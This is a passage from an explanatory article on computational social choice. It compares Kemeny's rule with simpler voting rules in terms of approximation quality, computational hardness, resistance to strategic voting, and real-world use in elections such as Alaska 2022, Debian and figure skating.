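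Copeland's rule has a ratio of 4, which Phung and Hamel prove in a similar way. For each candidate x, they count the opponents who beat x. For any voter, the number of candidates ranked above x differs from this count by at most the number of x's contests in which the voter is in the minority. Summed over all candidates and voters, these differences total at most twice the sum of the minorities. Copeland's ranking sorts candidates by these counts, so it is at least as close to them as any ballot is. Its footrule distances to the ballots therefore add up to at most four times the sum of the minorities. Its Kemeny score cannot exceed the total of these distances, and every ranking scores at least the sum of the minorities.

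Freund and Williamson (2015), in *Rank Aggregation*, show that no rule that uses only the direction of the majorities can guarantee a ratio below 2. In an example equivalent to theirs, k voters have the ballot abc, k have bca and one has cab. The majorities form a cycle, so Copeland's rule ties all three candidates and may return any order. With k = 10, abc scores 22 and cba scores 41, and the ratio approaches 2 as k grows. The worst-case ratio for Copeland's rule is therefore between 2 and 4. Freund and Williamson also proved that the worst-case ratio of the random-walk method MC4, which did best in the web search tests by Dwork and colleagues, grows in proportion to m.

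A classification by Fagin, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *An Algorithmic View of Voting*, sorts voting methods by whether the rankings they produce stay within a constant factor of the optimum. Borda's and Copeland's rules do, and so does ranking by the median place on the ballots. Plurality, the single transferable vote and minimax do not. A single election is enough to show the problem with all three:

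| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 97 | a b c |
| 1 | b a c |
| 2 | c a b |

The Kemeny ranking is abc, with a score of 5. Plurality gives acb, because c has two first places and b has one. The single transferable vote also gives acb, because b is eliminated first. Minimax gives the same order, because b's worst defeat is 99 to 1 and c's is 98 to 2. All three rules correctly put a first, but they rank c above b, although 98 of the 100 voters prefer b to c. The ranking acb scores 101, about 20 times the optimum. With 997 voters in the first row instead of 97, the ratio is about 200.

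Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule get this example right, but they have no constant ratio either, because a long chain of majorities can override a nearly unanimous preference. Suppose there are ten groups of candidates, numbered 1 to 10, and all voters agree on the order within each group. Groups 1 and 10 have 1,000 candidates each, and the others have one each. For each group, ten voters list the groups in circular order starting with that group. One more voter lists them from 1 to 10. Then 91 of the 101 voters rank each group above the next, while 90 rank group 10 above group 1.

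Both rules put group 1 above group 10, because every link in the chain from group 1 to group 10 has one more vote than the majority that prefers group 10 to group 1. This contradicts 90 voters on a million pairs. Moving group 1 to the bottom contradicts only 11 voters on those pairs and lowers the Kemeny score to less than a seventh of its previous value. With more groups in the circle, the ratio between the two scores grows without limit.

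In the election with 28 voters, even the worst possible ranking scores only 1.4 times the optimum, so a bound of 4 or 5 times the optimum rules out no ranking. When voters agree on most pairs, however, Borda's and Copeland's rules cannot score far above the optimum, whereas plurality can.

### Results on simulated ballots

Boehmer and colleagues measured how far the rankings from scoring rules usually are from the Kemeny ranking. They compared three ways of turning points into a ranking. The first sorts the candidates by total points. The second repeatedly puts the winner in the highest free place and recounts without that candidate. The third does the same with the loser and the lowest free place, as in Baldwin's rule and the single transferable vote.

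In the 28-voter election, sorting the candidates by total Borda score gives b, a, c, d. Repeatedly removing the loser and recounting gives a, b, c, d. Repeatedly removing the winner and recounting gives the Kemeny ranking, b, c, d, a, because c has the highest score once b is removed, and d then beats a.

The experiment used 10,000 elections at each of 11 levels of disagreement, from identical ballots to completely random ones. Each election had 100 voters and ten candidates and was drawn from Mallows' model. All three Borda methods stayed close to the Kemeny ranking. The share of candidate pairs they ordered differently rose from zero for identical ballots to about a tenth, or four or five of the 45 pairs, for random ones.

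Plurality did much worse when it sorted candidates by their totals or repeatedly removed the loser than when it repeatedly removed the winner and recounted. If all ballots rank the ten candidates identically, one candidate has every first place and the other nine tie, so breaking ties at random puts 18 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order on average. Removing the winner avoids this because every candidate eventually reaches the top of the ballots. That version was closest to the Kemeny ranking at every level of disagreement, and very close as long as the average ballot differed from the central ranking on no more than a quarter of the pairs. Tests with a different model, which represents voters and candidates as points in space, gave similar results.

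It also makes sense to judge the rules by measures other than their distance to the Kemeny ranking. In the same simulations, removing losers was particularly good at identifying the best candidates, while removing winners was better at keeping weak candidates out of high places.

If ballots are noisy reports of one true order, rules based on majorities need hardly any more votes than Kemeny's to recover it. Procaccia and Shah studied how many ballots from Mallows' model a rule needs to do this. For every rule that follows the majorities whenever they contain no cycle, including Kemeny's, Copeland's and ranked pairs, the number grows only with the logarithm of m, and no rule can improve on that rate. Plurality needs far more ballots. With enough ballots from this model, the majority cycles disappear and the rules that follow majorities all return the same ranking.

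## What does the hardness mean for the design of voting rules?

The simple rules are fast but can override more of the voters' preferences than necessary, while Kemeny's rule avoids this but takes more computing time. In 1989 Bartholdi and colleagues suggested that "impracticality theorems" imply that no fast rule can have the properties that make Kemeny's rule attractive. Such a theorem shows that every rule meeting certain standards of fairness needs excessive computation in the worst case. As Faliszewski and colleagues explain, the motivation was that a voting rule with excellent mathematical properties has no practical use if nobody can work out who won.

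*An Operations Research Look at Voting* (Trick, 2009) gives the best-known theorem of this kind, which is that every voting rule that is neutral, is consistent and meets a version of the Condorcet criterion is NP-hard. This follows because Kemeny's rule is the only rule with all three properties, and it is NP-hard.

### The three properties

The first premise comes from Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*. They consider rules that return rankings, usually one but several if there is a tie, and they define the three properties as follows:

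- Neutrality: if the candidates swap names on all the ballots, they swap names in the result too.
- Consistency: if two separate groups of voters have some resulting rankings in common, the two groups together get exactly those shared rankings.
- The Condorcet property: if a majority prefers x to y, no resulting ranking has y directly above x. If x and y tie and stand next to each other in a resulting ranking, the same ranking with x and y swapped is also a result.

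A rule with the Condorcet property ranks a Condorcet winner first, by the earlier argument about neighbours. Kemeny's rule has this property because swapping two neighbours changes the score only by their margin. Kemeny's rule is also consistent, because a ranking's score for the combined voters is the sum of its scores in the two groups. If some ranking has the lowest score in both groups, it also has the lowest sum, and any ranking that is not lowest in both has a higher sum.

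### Why only Kemeny's rule qualifies

The 21-voter example shows how the properties work together. The Condorcet property alone allows ABC, BCA and CAB, since each of them puts every candidate above a neighbour whom that candidate beats. To see what the other two properties add, split the voters into two groups:

| Group | ABC | BCA | CAB | Majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine voters | 3 | 3 | 3 | A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 3 |
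| Twelve voters | 6 | 5 | 1 | A over B by 2, B over C by 10, A and C tie |

For the nine voters, the Condorcet property again leaves ABC, BCA and CAB as possible results. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same set of ballots but turns ABC into BCA and BCA into CAB. A neutral rule must therefore return all three rankings.

For the twelve voters, only ABC is possible. BCA has the tied candidates C and A next to each other, so if BCA were a result, BAC would be one too. But BAC has B directly above A, who beats B. Similarly, if CAB were a result, ACB would be one too, and ACB has C directly above B, who beats C. The two groups share only ABC, so a consistent rule must return ABC, the Kemeny ranking, for all 21 voters.

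Young and Levenglick prove the case of three candidates by splitting the votes into simple parts like these. For more candidates, they use geometry. Consistency implies that if two tables of margins lead to the same ranking, so does any mixture of them. The tables that lead to a given ranking therefore form a convex region, and the boundary between two neighbouring regions lies exactly where the two rankings have equal Kemeny scores.

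### Why consistency cannot be about winners

A similar-sounding condition is that if two groups elect the same candidate, they should also elect that candidate when combined. No rule that meets the Condorcet criterion satisfies it.

Suppose that a rule elects A in the 21-voter election, and that in a second group of 15 voters, eight rank ACB and seven rank CAB. In the second group, A beats C by 8 to 7 and B by 15 to 0, so A wins as the Condorcet winner. But among all 36 voters, C beats both A and B by 19 to 17, so C must win even though A won in both groups. The same conflict arises if the rule elects B in the 21-voter election and the second group has three BAC voters and two ABC voters, or if it elects C and the second group has four CBA voters and three BCA voters. Young and Levenglick prove that such a group exists for any votes without a Condorcet winner.

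Kemeny's rule elects A in each of the two groups but C in the combined election. It still counts as consistent because the condition for rankings applies only when the groups share a ranking, and here the rule produces ABC for the 21 voters and ACB for the 15 voters.

In his slides, Trick states the impracticality theorem with consistency defined for winners. Read literally, that version is true only because no rule has all three properties. The theorem is informative only with consistency defined for rankings, a property that matters less to organisations that need just a winner. Under Kemeny's rule, two branches of a club could both elect A while the club as a whole elects C.

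### Giving up one property

The second premise has become stronger since 1989, because Peters proved that computing the Kemeny rankings is NP-hard even for three voters. A rule that has the three properties for electorates of every size must return those rankings, so restricting it to small panels does not avoid the hardness. A designer who wants a fast rule for any number of candidates has to give up one of the properties.

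Copeland's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule give up consistency. For ranked pairs, two groups can agree on a ranking that the combined electorate rejects. Suppose that two groups have these margins, which some set of ballots can produce because all the margins within each group are odd:

| Majority | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| d over a | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| a over b | 11 | 1 | 12 |
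| b over d | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| a over c | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| c over d | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| b over c | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the first group, ranked pairs locks a over b and b over d, then skips d over a because it would complete a cycle, which gives abcd. In the second group, the chain runs through c instead of b, and the result is again abcd. In the combined electorate, d's victory over a is the largest majority, so the rule locks it first. It then locks a over b and a over c and skips d's two defeats. This gives dabc, so d wins even though the rule ranked it last in both groups. Kemeny's rule returns abcd all three times, because in the combined electorate the penalty for overriding d's victory over a is 14, while the penalty for overriding d's two defeats is 20.

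Borda's rule, plurality and other points rules are consistent, since points from two groups add up, but they lack the Condorcet property. They can reject a candidate who beats every other, as in the example with 81 voters. Young and Levenglick cite an earlier theorem by Young about rules that elect winners and treat all voters and all candidates alike. Among these, the only rules that satisfy the consistency condition for winners are the points rules, including those that use a second scale of points to break ties.

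A third option is to limit the number of candidates. The hardness result then no longer applies, and exact methods handle 20 candidates in seconds. If more people want to stand, however, another rule must choose the finalists, and that rule then decides part of the outcome. For m candidates, dynamic programming reduces the dominant factor in the running time from m! to about 2^m × m². Trick's slides are therefore too pessimistic in stating that there is no use trying to reduce the m! factor. NP-hardness makes a polynomial-time method unlikely, but it doesn't rule out improvements of this size.

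### An approximation is a different voting rule

A designer can also keep Kemeny's rule as the ideal and use a fast algorithm that approximates it. A nearly optimal ranking may be just as good as the best one for a search engine, but in an election a small difference in score can change who wins. KwikSort guarantees a low expected score, yet in the 21-voter example it elects each of the three candidates with probability one third.

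In *Socially Desirable Approximations for Dodgson's Voting Rule*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2014) treat an approximation algorithm as "a voting rule in its own right" and judge it by the properties that theorists expect of voting rules as well as by its approximation ratio. Kemeny's rule is the only one with neutrality, consistency and the Condorcet property, so any neutral approximation that sometimes returns a different result must lack at least one of the other two.

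Dodgson's rule is NP-hard and has two other well-known defects. It is not monotonic, so a winner can lose because some voters move that candidate up on their ballots. It is also not homogeneous, so copying every ballot the same number of times can change the winner. Suppose x beats y by 4 votes and ties with ten other candidates, all of whom y beats easily. Suppose also that each vote a candidate still needs takes one swap. Then x needs ten swaps to become a Condorcet winner and y needs only three, so y wins. If every ballot is copied ten times, x still needs ten swaps, because one extra vote breaks a tie in an electorate of any size. But y now trails by 40 votes and needs 21 swaps, so x wins.

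Approximations can repair these defects, at different prices:

| Approximation of Dodgson's score | Ratio | Running time | Monotonic | Homogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted Dodgson rule | 2 | exponential | yes | no |
| Method based on linear programming | grows like log m | polynomial | yes | no |
| Tideman's simplified Dodgson rule | grows like m log m | polynomial | yes | yes |

Tideman's rule elects the candidate whose defeats have the smallest total margin. In the 21-voter example this is A, with 3.

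Caragiannis and colleagues prove that none of these ratios can be substantially improved. Even with unlimited computing time, no monotonic approximation has a ratio below 2, and no homogeneous one does better than a constant multiple of m log m. No polynomial-time approximation does better than a constant multiple of log m unless P equals NP. Dodgson's rule is therefore fairly close to a monotonic rule but far from any homogeneous one when there are many candidates. A typical political election has few candidates, so m log m is small and Tideman's rule, which is easy to compute, is a reasonable substitute for Dodgson's.

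Any approximation of Dodgson's score with a finite ratio also meets the Condorcet criterion. A Condorcet winner needs no swaps, so its approximate score is at most the ratio times zero, which is zero, while every other candidate scores at least 1. This argument fails for Kemeny's rule because the best Kemeny score is above zero unless all the voters agree, so a good ratio does not guarantee that a Condorcet winner is ranked first.

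For some rules no useful approximation exists unless P equals NP. *On the approximability of Dodgson and Young elections* shows that Young scores are NP-hard to approximate within any factor. Dodgson's ranking is also NP-hard to approximate. Caragiannis and colleagues argue that the ranking is hard to approximate when the candidates have very similar scores, so by Dodgson's own standard it hardly matters which of them wins. That is a reasonable view of the rule's purpose, but a candidate who lost because of the approximation is unlikely to accept it.

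### How ties bring the hardness back

A neutral rule can be hard to compute even if it gives up consistency. Ranked pairs is fast with a fixed tie-breaking order, but it is no longer neutral, because if two voters disagree about two candidates, the candidate whom the order favours wins. Tideman's original version stays neutral by returning every ranking that some tie-breaking order produces. Brill and Fischer proved in *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method* that deciding whether a given candidate wins under this version is NP-complete.

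Their proof turns tie-breaking into a choice between true and false. It starts from a list of conditions such as "x is true or y is false". Each variable x has four candidates, here called t, f, t′ and f′, with a cycle among them:

- t beats f′ by 4
- f′ beats f by 2
- f beats t′ by 4
- t′ beats t by 2

Ranked pairs locks the two larger majorities first and can then lock only one of the two smaller ones. The tie-breaking order decides which. The variable x counts as true if the rule locks t′ over t and false if it locks f′ over f.

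Each condition has one candidate, who loses by 2 to t if the condition contains "x is true" and to f if it contains "x is false". Another candidate, d, beats every t′ and f′ by 2 and loses by 2 to every condition's candidate. For d to come first, the rule must skip all of d's defeats, which requires a locked chain from d to each condition's candidate. The chain from d through t′ and t exists only if x is true and the condition contains "x is true". Likewise, the chain through f′ and f exists only if x is false and the condition contains "x is false". So d can win exactly when some choice of values satisfies all the conditions.

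For this version, it is still easy to find a winner, by using any tie-breaking order, and to check whether a given ranking is a possible result. Both tasks are hard under Kemeny's rule.

Brill and Fischer expect ranked pairs to be easy to compute in most real elections because equal margins are rare when there are many voters. But on a panel of three judges, the only possible margins are 1 and 3, so with three or more candidates some margins are always equal. One solution is to break these ties by the ballot of a designated voter, such as the chair. This is fast and neutral, but it gives one voter more influence than the others. Drawing that voter by lot treats the voters equally but makes the result partly random. Schulze's rule avoids this problem because comparing the strongest chains identifies all the tied winners at once.

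### Can difficulty prevent strategic voting?

Computational hardness may also have a benefit. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give an example of strategic voting under plurality, with ties going to the alphabetically first candidate. One voter votes for a, another for b, and a third prefers c to b and b to a. If the third voter votes honestly for c, all three candidates tie and a wins. If the third voter votes for b instead, b wins, which that voter prefers to a.

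In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a voting rule always names a single winner and any of at least three candidates can win, then either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting preferences. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed computing time as a defence. If it takes too long to find a false ballot that helps the voter, it may not matter that one exists.

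Under plurality, Borda's rule, Copeland's rule and minimax, a voter who knows all the other ballots can use a simple procedure to find a ballot that makes their favourite candidate win, whenever such a ballot exists. The voter puts the favourite first, then fills each next place with any remaining candidate who can go there without scoring higher than the favourite. This works because, with the other ballots fixed, a candidate's score depends only on who ranks below that candidate on the voter's ballot.

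The procedure fails for second-order Copeland, a tie-breaking method similar to ones used by chess federations. When candidates tie on Copeland score, this method elects the one whose defeated opponents have the highest total Copeland score. Each victory the voter arranges for one candidate also helps the rivals who beat that candidate, so the voter can no longer fill the ballot one place at a time. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a successful ballot is NP-complete, although counting the votes is easy.

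Counting and manipulating are therefore separate tasks, and a rule can be hard in one and easy in the other:

| Rule | Finding the winner | Finding a ballot that elects a given candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda, Copeland, minimax, Schulze | polynomial | polynomial |
| Second-order Copeland, ranked pairs with a fixed tie-breaking order | polynomial | NP-complete |

Parkes and Xia (2012), in *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison Between Schulze's Rule and Ranked Pairs*, count this difference in favour of ranked pairs. The difficulty of manipulation also depends on how many voters cooperate. Under Borda's rule, a single voter can find the right ballot quickly, but the problem is NP-complete for two voters acting together. Menton and Singh (2011), in *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*, point out that under some rules the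 complexity meant to stop manipulators can also make the winner hard to find.

### Why the protection is weak

Hardness gives no protection against manipulation when there are few candidates. A voter facing five candidates can try all 120 ballots, provided that counting is easy. With many candidates, NP-hardness still concerns only the worst case. The worst case matters less to a manipulator than to an election official, because the official needs the right result every time, while a manipulator gains from a method that often works. Trick makes this distinction too, and expects fast but fallible methods to be of little use for finding winners but more useful for manipulation.

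Conitzer and Sandholm give such a method in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*. The manipulators first work out who wins if they cast arbitrary ballots. Then, for each other candidate, they work out who wins if they all rank that candidate first and the original winner last, stopping as soon as the winner changes. In the plurality example, a vote for c elects a, and the ballot bca elects b. With 50 candidates, the method needs at most 50 counts.

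The method is certain to find every candidate the manipulators can elect if there are exactly two such candidates and the original winner loses when all the manipulators rank the other first and the original winner last. If most manipulable elections meet these conditions, a rule whose votes can be counted quickly can't be hard to manipulate in most cases.

The second condition is natural, since moving a candidate up should normally help that candidate. The first is likely to hold in large elections because the leading scores tend to spread out, making a near-tie among three candidates much rarer than one between two. In simulations with ballots scattered around a true order, Conitzer and Sandholm found that a large fraction of manipulable elections met both conditions under all the common rules they tested. It is easy to design a rule that is always hard to manipulate, for example by counting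 only ballots that contain the solution to a difficult factoring problem, but voters would not want to use such a rule.

Results for particular rules are similar. Conitzer and Walsh report that an algorithm for manipulating the single transferable vote, which is NP-hard to manipulate, often found successful ballots quickly even with hundreds of candidates. These tests assume that the manipulators know how everyone else votes. In a large secret ballot they don't, and that is probably a stronger protection than the computing time.

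### Strategic voting under Kemeny's rule

Conitzer and Sandholm's method requires a rule that is easy to count, so their result does not cover Kemeny's rule. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra found that choosing the ballots under Kemeny's rule can be trivial. A group that wants ranking X to be the result does best if every member votes X.

The reason is the triangle inequality. A ballot can improve X's score relative to any other ranking Y's by at most the distance between X and Y. The ballot X achieves this maximum against every Y at once, so no other ballot can help X more.

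Voters can still gain by misreporting their preferences. In the 21-voter example, A wins, although the eight BCA voters rank A last. If six of them vote CAB instead, B's majority over C shrinks from 13 to 1, while A beats B by 17 and C still beats A by 3. The Kemeny ranking becomes CAB, so C wins, and these six voters prefer C to A. They submitted the ranking they wanted as the result, even though it puts their favourite, B, last.

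The group may still be unable to tell whether its plan will succeed, because deciding whether X becomes a Kemeny ranking when all the members vote X is coNP-complete, just like checking a ranking in an ordinary election. In small elections, manipulators can answer the question with an exact solver as easily as officials can.

If the group only wants a certain candidate to win, it must also choose among all the rankings with that candidate on top. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra conjecture that this problem is complete for a class in which checking a proposed solution may itself require an NP solver. That class is probably larger than Theta-2-p. They proved this for a version of Slater's rule in which candidates have weights, even with a single manipulator. Under Borda's rule, by contrast, the result is easy to compute, but unless P equals NP, no fast method finds the ballots a group should cast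 to get a particular ranking.

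## Why do organisations and engineers use simple rules?

Computing time can explain the use of simple rules only where a Kemeny ranking takes long to compute, which is rare in public elections. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined nearly 2,000 real ranked-ballot elections, which averaged five candidates in the United States, six in Australia and seven in Scotland. Seven candidates have 5,040 possible rankings, which a laptop can score in an instant. The American elections averaged 70,794 voters, but with five candidates the ballots reduce to ten margins, one for each pair of candidates.

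The rules in use vary a good deal:

| Rule | Documented uses |
|---|---|
| Plurality | Most elections in the United States |
| Instant runoff (the single transferable vote for one seat) | Alaska, Maine, Minneapolis, Oakland; local and state elections in Australia |
| Single transferable vote for several seats | Scottish local councils |
| Borda's rule | Choice of presidential nominees by Kiribati's legislature; two minority seats in Slovenia's parliament; weekly rankings of US college teams |
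| Other scales of points | Parliament of Nauru (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on); baseball's player awards (14, 9, 8, down to 1) |
| Copeland's rule with a Borda tie-break | International figure skating, 1998 to 2004 |
| Schulze's rule | The Debian software project |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | Search software |

*An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) lists most of the uses of points rules. Fox and Bruyns know of no political election that uses Copeland's rule, ranked pairs or Schulze's rule. A computer can apply all three quickly, so slow computation can't be the reason governments avoid rules based on pairwise majorities.

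### How often do majorities run in a circle?

Without a majority cycle or a tie, the order of the pairwise majorities is the Kemeny ranking, and nobody needs to search for it. Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022 is an example. The ballots that Fox and Bruyns tabulate give these counts:

| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Begich against Palin | 101,241 to 63,709 | 37,532 |
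| Begich against Peltola | 87,989 to 79,434 | 8,555 |
| Peltola against Palin | 91,244 to 86,175 | 5,069 |

The Kemeny ranking is Begich, Peltola, Palin, and finding it took three comparisons.

Most real elections are like this, at least at the top. Todd and Volić counted how often a Condorcet winner exists:

| Collection | Elections | With a Condorcet winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 536 | 99.6% |
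| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 | 98.7% |
| Australia, 2015–2023 | 328 | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 | 73.6% |

Only 16 of the 1,936 elections in the first three rows had no Condorcet winner. (The American collection includes 28 elections of officers of the American Psychological Association.) If voters ranked five candidates at random, about a quarter of large elections would have no Condorcet winner. McCune and Wilson (2026) studied an overlapping collection in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* and call the lack of a Condorcet winner atypical for ranked-ballot elections. Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023) put the share of elections with a Condorcet winner at 99.0 percent.

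The online polls come from a free website that anyone can use to rank anything. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots. Ties are common with so few ballots, and a tie can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle. The 73.6 percent figure therefore doesn't show how many polls had cycles, but it does show that such problems, though nearly absent from public elections, are not nearly absent from every small group.

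An election with a Condorcet winner can still have a cycle among the losing candidates. McCune and McCune found such cycles in two of New York City's 2021 council primaries. A cycle of this kind affects the complete ranking but not who wins a single office, because every Kemeny ranking still puts the Condorcet winner first.

Surveys also suggest that majority cycles are rare in national elections. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used post-election surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which respondents rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and found a Condorcet winner in all 212 parliamentary elections and in 40 of the 41 presidential ones. The exception was Peru in 2011, where the cycle disappeared after they weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups. Five of the 8,099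 groups of three parties or candidates formed a cycle.

Their explanation is that most voters judge parties largely by ideological distance, so few rank the party in the middle last. As a result, even very close contests seldom produce a cycle. In the Dutch survey of 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would create a cycle. But only respondents who ranked GroenLinks above the VVD and the VVD above D66 favoured both reversals, and they made up just 50 of the 938. The evidence is limited because the surveys cover at most nine parties and treat each country as one district.

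### How often do simple rules miss a Condorcet winner?

Alaska used instant runoff, which eliminated Begich first because he had the fewest first-place votes (53,834). Peltola then beat Palin and won the seat. Plurality would also have elected Peltola, although a majority of the voters with a preference between Peltola and Begich preferred Begich. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, instant runoff elected Bob Kiss, plurality would have elected Kurt Wright, and the Condorcet winner was Andy Montroll.

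Both are examples of a centre squeeze. A compromise candidate is the second choice of many voters but the first choice of few, so instant runoff eliminates that candidate before those second choices count. McCune and Wilson identify two more from 2021: the mayoral election in Hunters Hill, Australia, and a council election in Moab, Utah.

These misses are rare. Todd and Volić describe two among the 536 American elections with a Condorcet winner, but do not give a full count. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* reports that instant runoff and rules that meet the Condorcet criterion agree in the overwhelming majority of about 4,000 ranked-ballot elections.

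In Barbaro and Kurella's surveys, the Condorcet winner became the largest party in only 68 percent of the 26 parliamentary elections held under plurality, far below the near-perfect record of instant runoff. The estimate is rough because there were so few elections, and their interval for the true share runs from 51 to 81 percent. National surveys also ignore the districts in which these countries elect their members. In Mexico's 2000 presidential election, Vicente Fox won the most votes although, according to the survey, he would have lost to each rival one to one. The Condorcet winner, Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas Solórzano, came third. Borda's rule did far better than plurality in the same surveys, as 93.4 percent of its winners were Condorcet winners.

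An organisation therefore gains much more by moving from plurality to any reasonable rule with ranked ballots than by moving from instant runoff to Kemeny's rule. This weakens the incentive to adopt a less familiar method, however fast it is to compute.

### Counting, checking and the law

Some voters find ranked ballots harder than plurality ballots. New America's *The Voting Experience* cites a survey by Donovan, Tolbert and Gracey in which 73 percent of voters in plurality cities found the instructions very easy to understand, compared with 61 percent in cities with ranked ballots. This is a reason to keep plurality, but it isn't a reason to prefer instant runoff to Kemeny's rule, because voters fill in the same ballot for both.

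Adding up results from many polling places is another common concern. Under plurality or Borda's rule, each polling place reports one total per candidate. Kemeny's rule needs the margin for each pair, and margins from different places can simply be added. Instant runoff is the awkward one, because a ballot's current choice depends on who has been eliminated everywhere. To report only once, a polling place would have to send separate totals for every possible set of remaining candidates:

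| Rule | Numbers to report | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda | m | 5 | 10 |
| Kemeny, Schulze, minimax | m(m − 1)/2 | 10 | 45 |
| Instant runoff | m(2^(m−1) − 1) | 75 | 5,110 |

Officials avoid this by collecting the ballots, or electronic records of them, in one place. So the need to add up local totals is a good argument for plurality, but it also favours Kemeny's rule over the ranked rule that governments use.

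Checking a result is also easy when there is a Condorcet winner. With five candidates, officials can verify the winner by recounting four two-way contests. With instant runoff, they must check each elimination, and software can get one wrong. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, an error in the counting procedure first gave the seat to Nick Resnick. After correcting the error, the county announced that Mike Hutchinson had won by 256 votes.

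That election did have a cycle. Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557 and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Kemeny's rule overrides Manigo's narrow win over Hutchinson and also elects Hutchinson. Officials would have to explain why the winner had lost a head-to-head contest, but that would be true under any rule when there is a cycle.

Law and habit can settle the choice before anyone compares the rules. Maine's constitution provides for electing the governor and state legislators by a plurality, and in 2017 the justices of the state's highest court advised that using instant runoff in general elections for those offices would violate it. Maine still elects its governor by plurality, though it uses instant runoff for federal elections and for primaries. Kemeny's rule would face the same objection. Where voters rank candidates, habit favours instant runoff because,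 as Todd and Volić note, most of the public takes "ranked choice voting" to mean that rule.

The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy acknowledges that rules meeting the Condorcet criterion did slightly better than instant runoff in its simulated elections, but it still credits instant runoff with "logistical and pragmatic advantages". Shorter computing time is probably not one of them, since pairwise counts are quick to compute.

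### Why Debian chose Schulze's rule

An organisation can adopt a complicated rule if its members are comfortable with one. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, approved a new counting method by 144 developers' votes to 16, according to its *Constitutional Amendment* (2003). That is a ratio of 9 to 1, and the project required 3 to 1.

When a developer asked on the project's mailing list why it needed such a complicated system, Raul Miller (2003) gave several reasons. The old rules were ambiguous when one option needed a supermajority and another did not. On some sets of ballots they did not determine a winner, so the project's secretary had to decide. The new method also gave voters little reason to vote strategically, and it could handle supermajorities and minimum turnout. Miller did not mention computing time. Another attraction, described in a December 2000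 proposal, was that a pairwise method would have given the same results in all the project's past votes.

The method, which amounts to Schulze's rule, first drops every option that fails to beat a default such as "further discussion" by the required ratio. It then compares the remaining options in pairs. If the leading options form a cycle, it drops the weakest victory among them and repeats until no victories are left among the leaders. In the 21-voter example, C's victory over A has the fewest voters behind it, so the method drops it, and A wins.

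The amendment's title describes the method as "clone proof", and according to a message that reopened the discussion in 2002, a committee had recommended it. Clones are options that every voter ranks next to each other, such as two versions of one resolution. Under a clone-proof rule, adding a clone of an option does not change whether that option or one of its clones wins, or which other option wins if none of them does.

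Kemeny's rule is not clone proof. In the election with 28 voters and four candidates, every voter ranks c and d next to each other. Without d, a beats b by 10, b beats c by 12 and c beats a by 6, so the Kemeny ranking overrides the margin of 6 and a wins. With d added, d also beats a by 6. Keeping a on top would now mean overriding margins that total 12, so the Kemeny ranking overrides a's margin of 10 over b instead, and b wins. Schulze's rule elects a both times. This is a serious objection to Kemeny's rule for Debian, which puts a resolution and its amended versions on the same ballot, and faster computers would not remove it.

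Debian's constitution also measures the strength of a victory by the number of voters on the winning side, not by the margin. The difference matters when voters leave some options unranked. In a 2021 council election in Minneapolis, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. By margins, Worlobah's victory is the weakest, and Kemeny's rule elects Arab. But only about 3,700 voters preferred Gordon to Worlobah, while each of the other two victories had more than 4,000 voters on the winning side. Debian's method would therefore drop Gordon's victory and elect Worlobah, who also won under instant runoff. Todd and Volić report that Worlobah wins under minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule too, which is consistent with counting winning votes but not with using margins.

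Debian's constitution addresses the need for trust by requiring the secretary to publish the votes in enough detail for anyone to verify the outcome.

### Pairwise wins in figure skating

In 1998 the International Skating Union introduced a pairwise rule for figure skating, the "one-by-one" system, which it later abandoned. The system ranked skaters by how many opponents they beat, where a win meant that a majority of judges had placed them ahead. It broke ties by counting how many times, over all judges and opponents, a judge had placed each tied skater ahead. This is Copeland's rule with a Borda tie-break.

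The previous system had embarrassed the sport because a late performance could reverse the order of two skaters who had already finished. At the 1997 European Championships, a skater far from the medals changed who won them. The new system made such reversals less likely but could not prevent them. Suppose that four of nine judges rank ABC, four rank BCA and one ranks CAB. After A and B have skated, A leads by 5 judges to 4. Once C has skated, C beats A by 5 to 4 and loses to B by 8 to 1, so each skater has one win. The tie-break gives B 12 points, A 9 and C 6, so B moves ahead of A.

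The International Skating Union abandoned placings after the 2002 Winter Olympics, when a French judge's statements about pressure to favour one pair caused a scandal. It replaced them with points for each jump, spin and other component of a performance, and the new system was fully in force by the 2004–05 season. Neither change was made because of computational difficulty, since a final with 24 skaters has only 276 pairs of skaters to compare.

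### Merging search results in milliseconds

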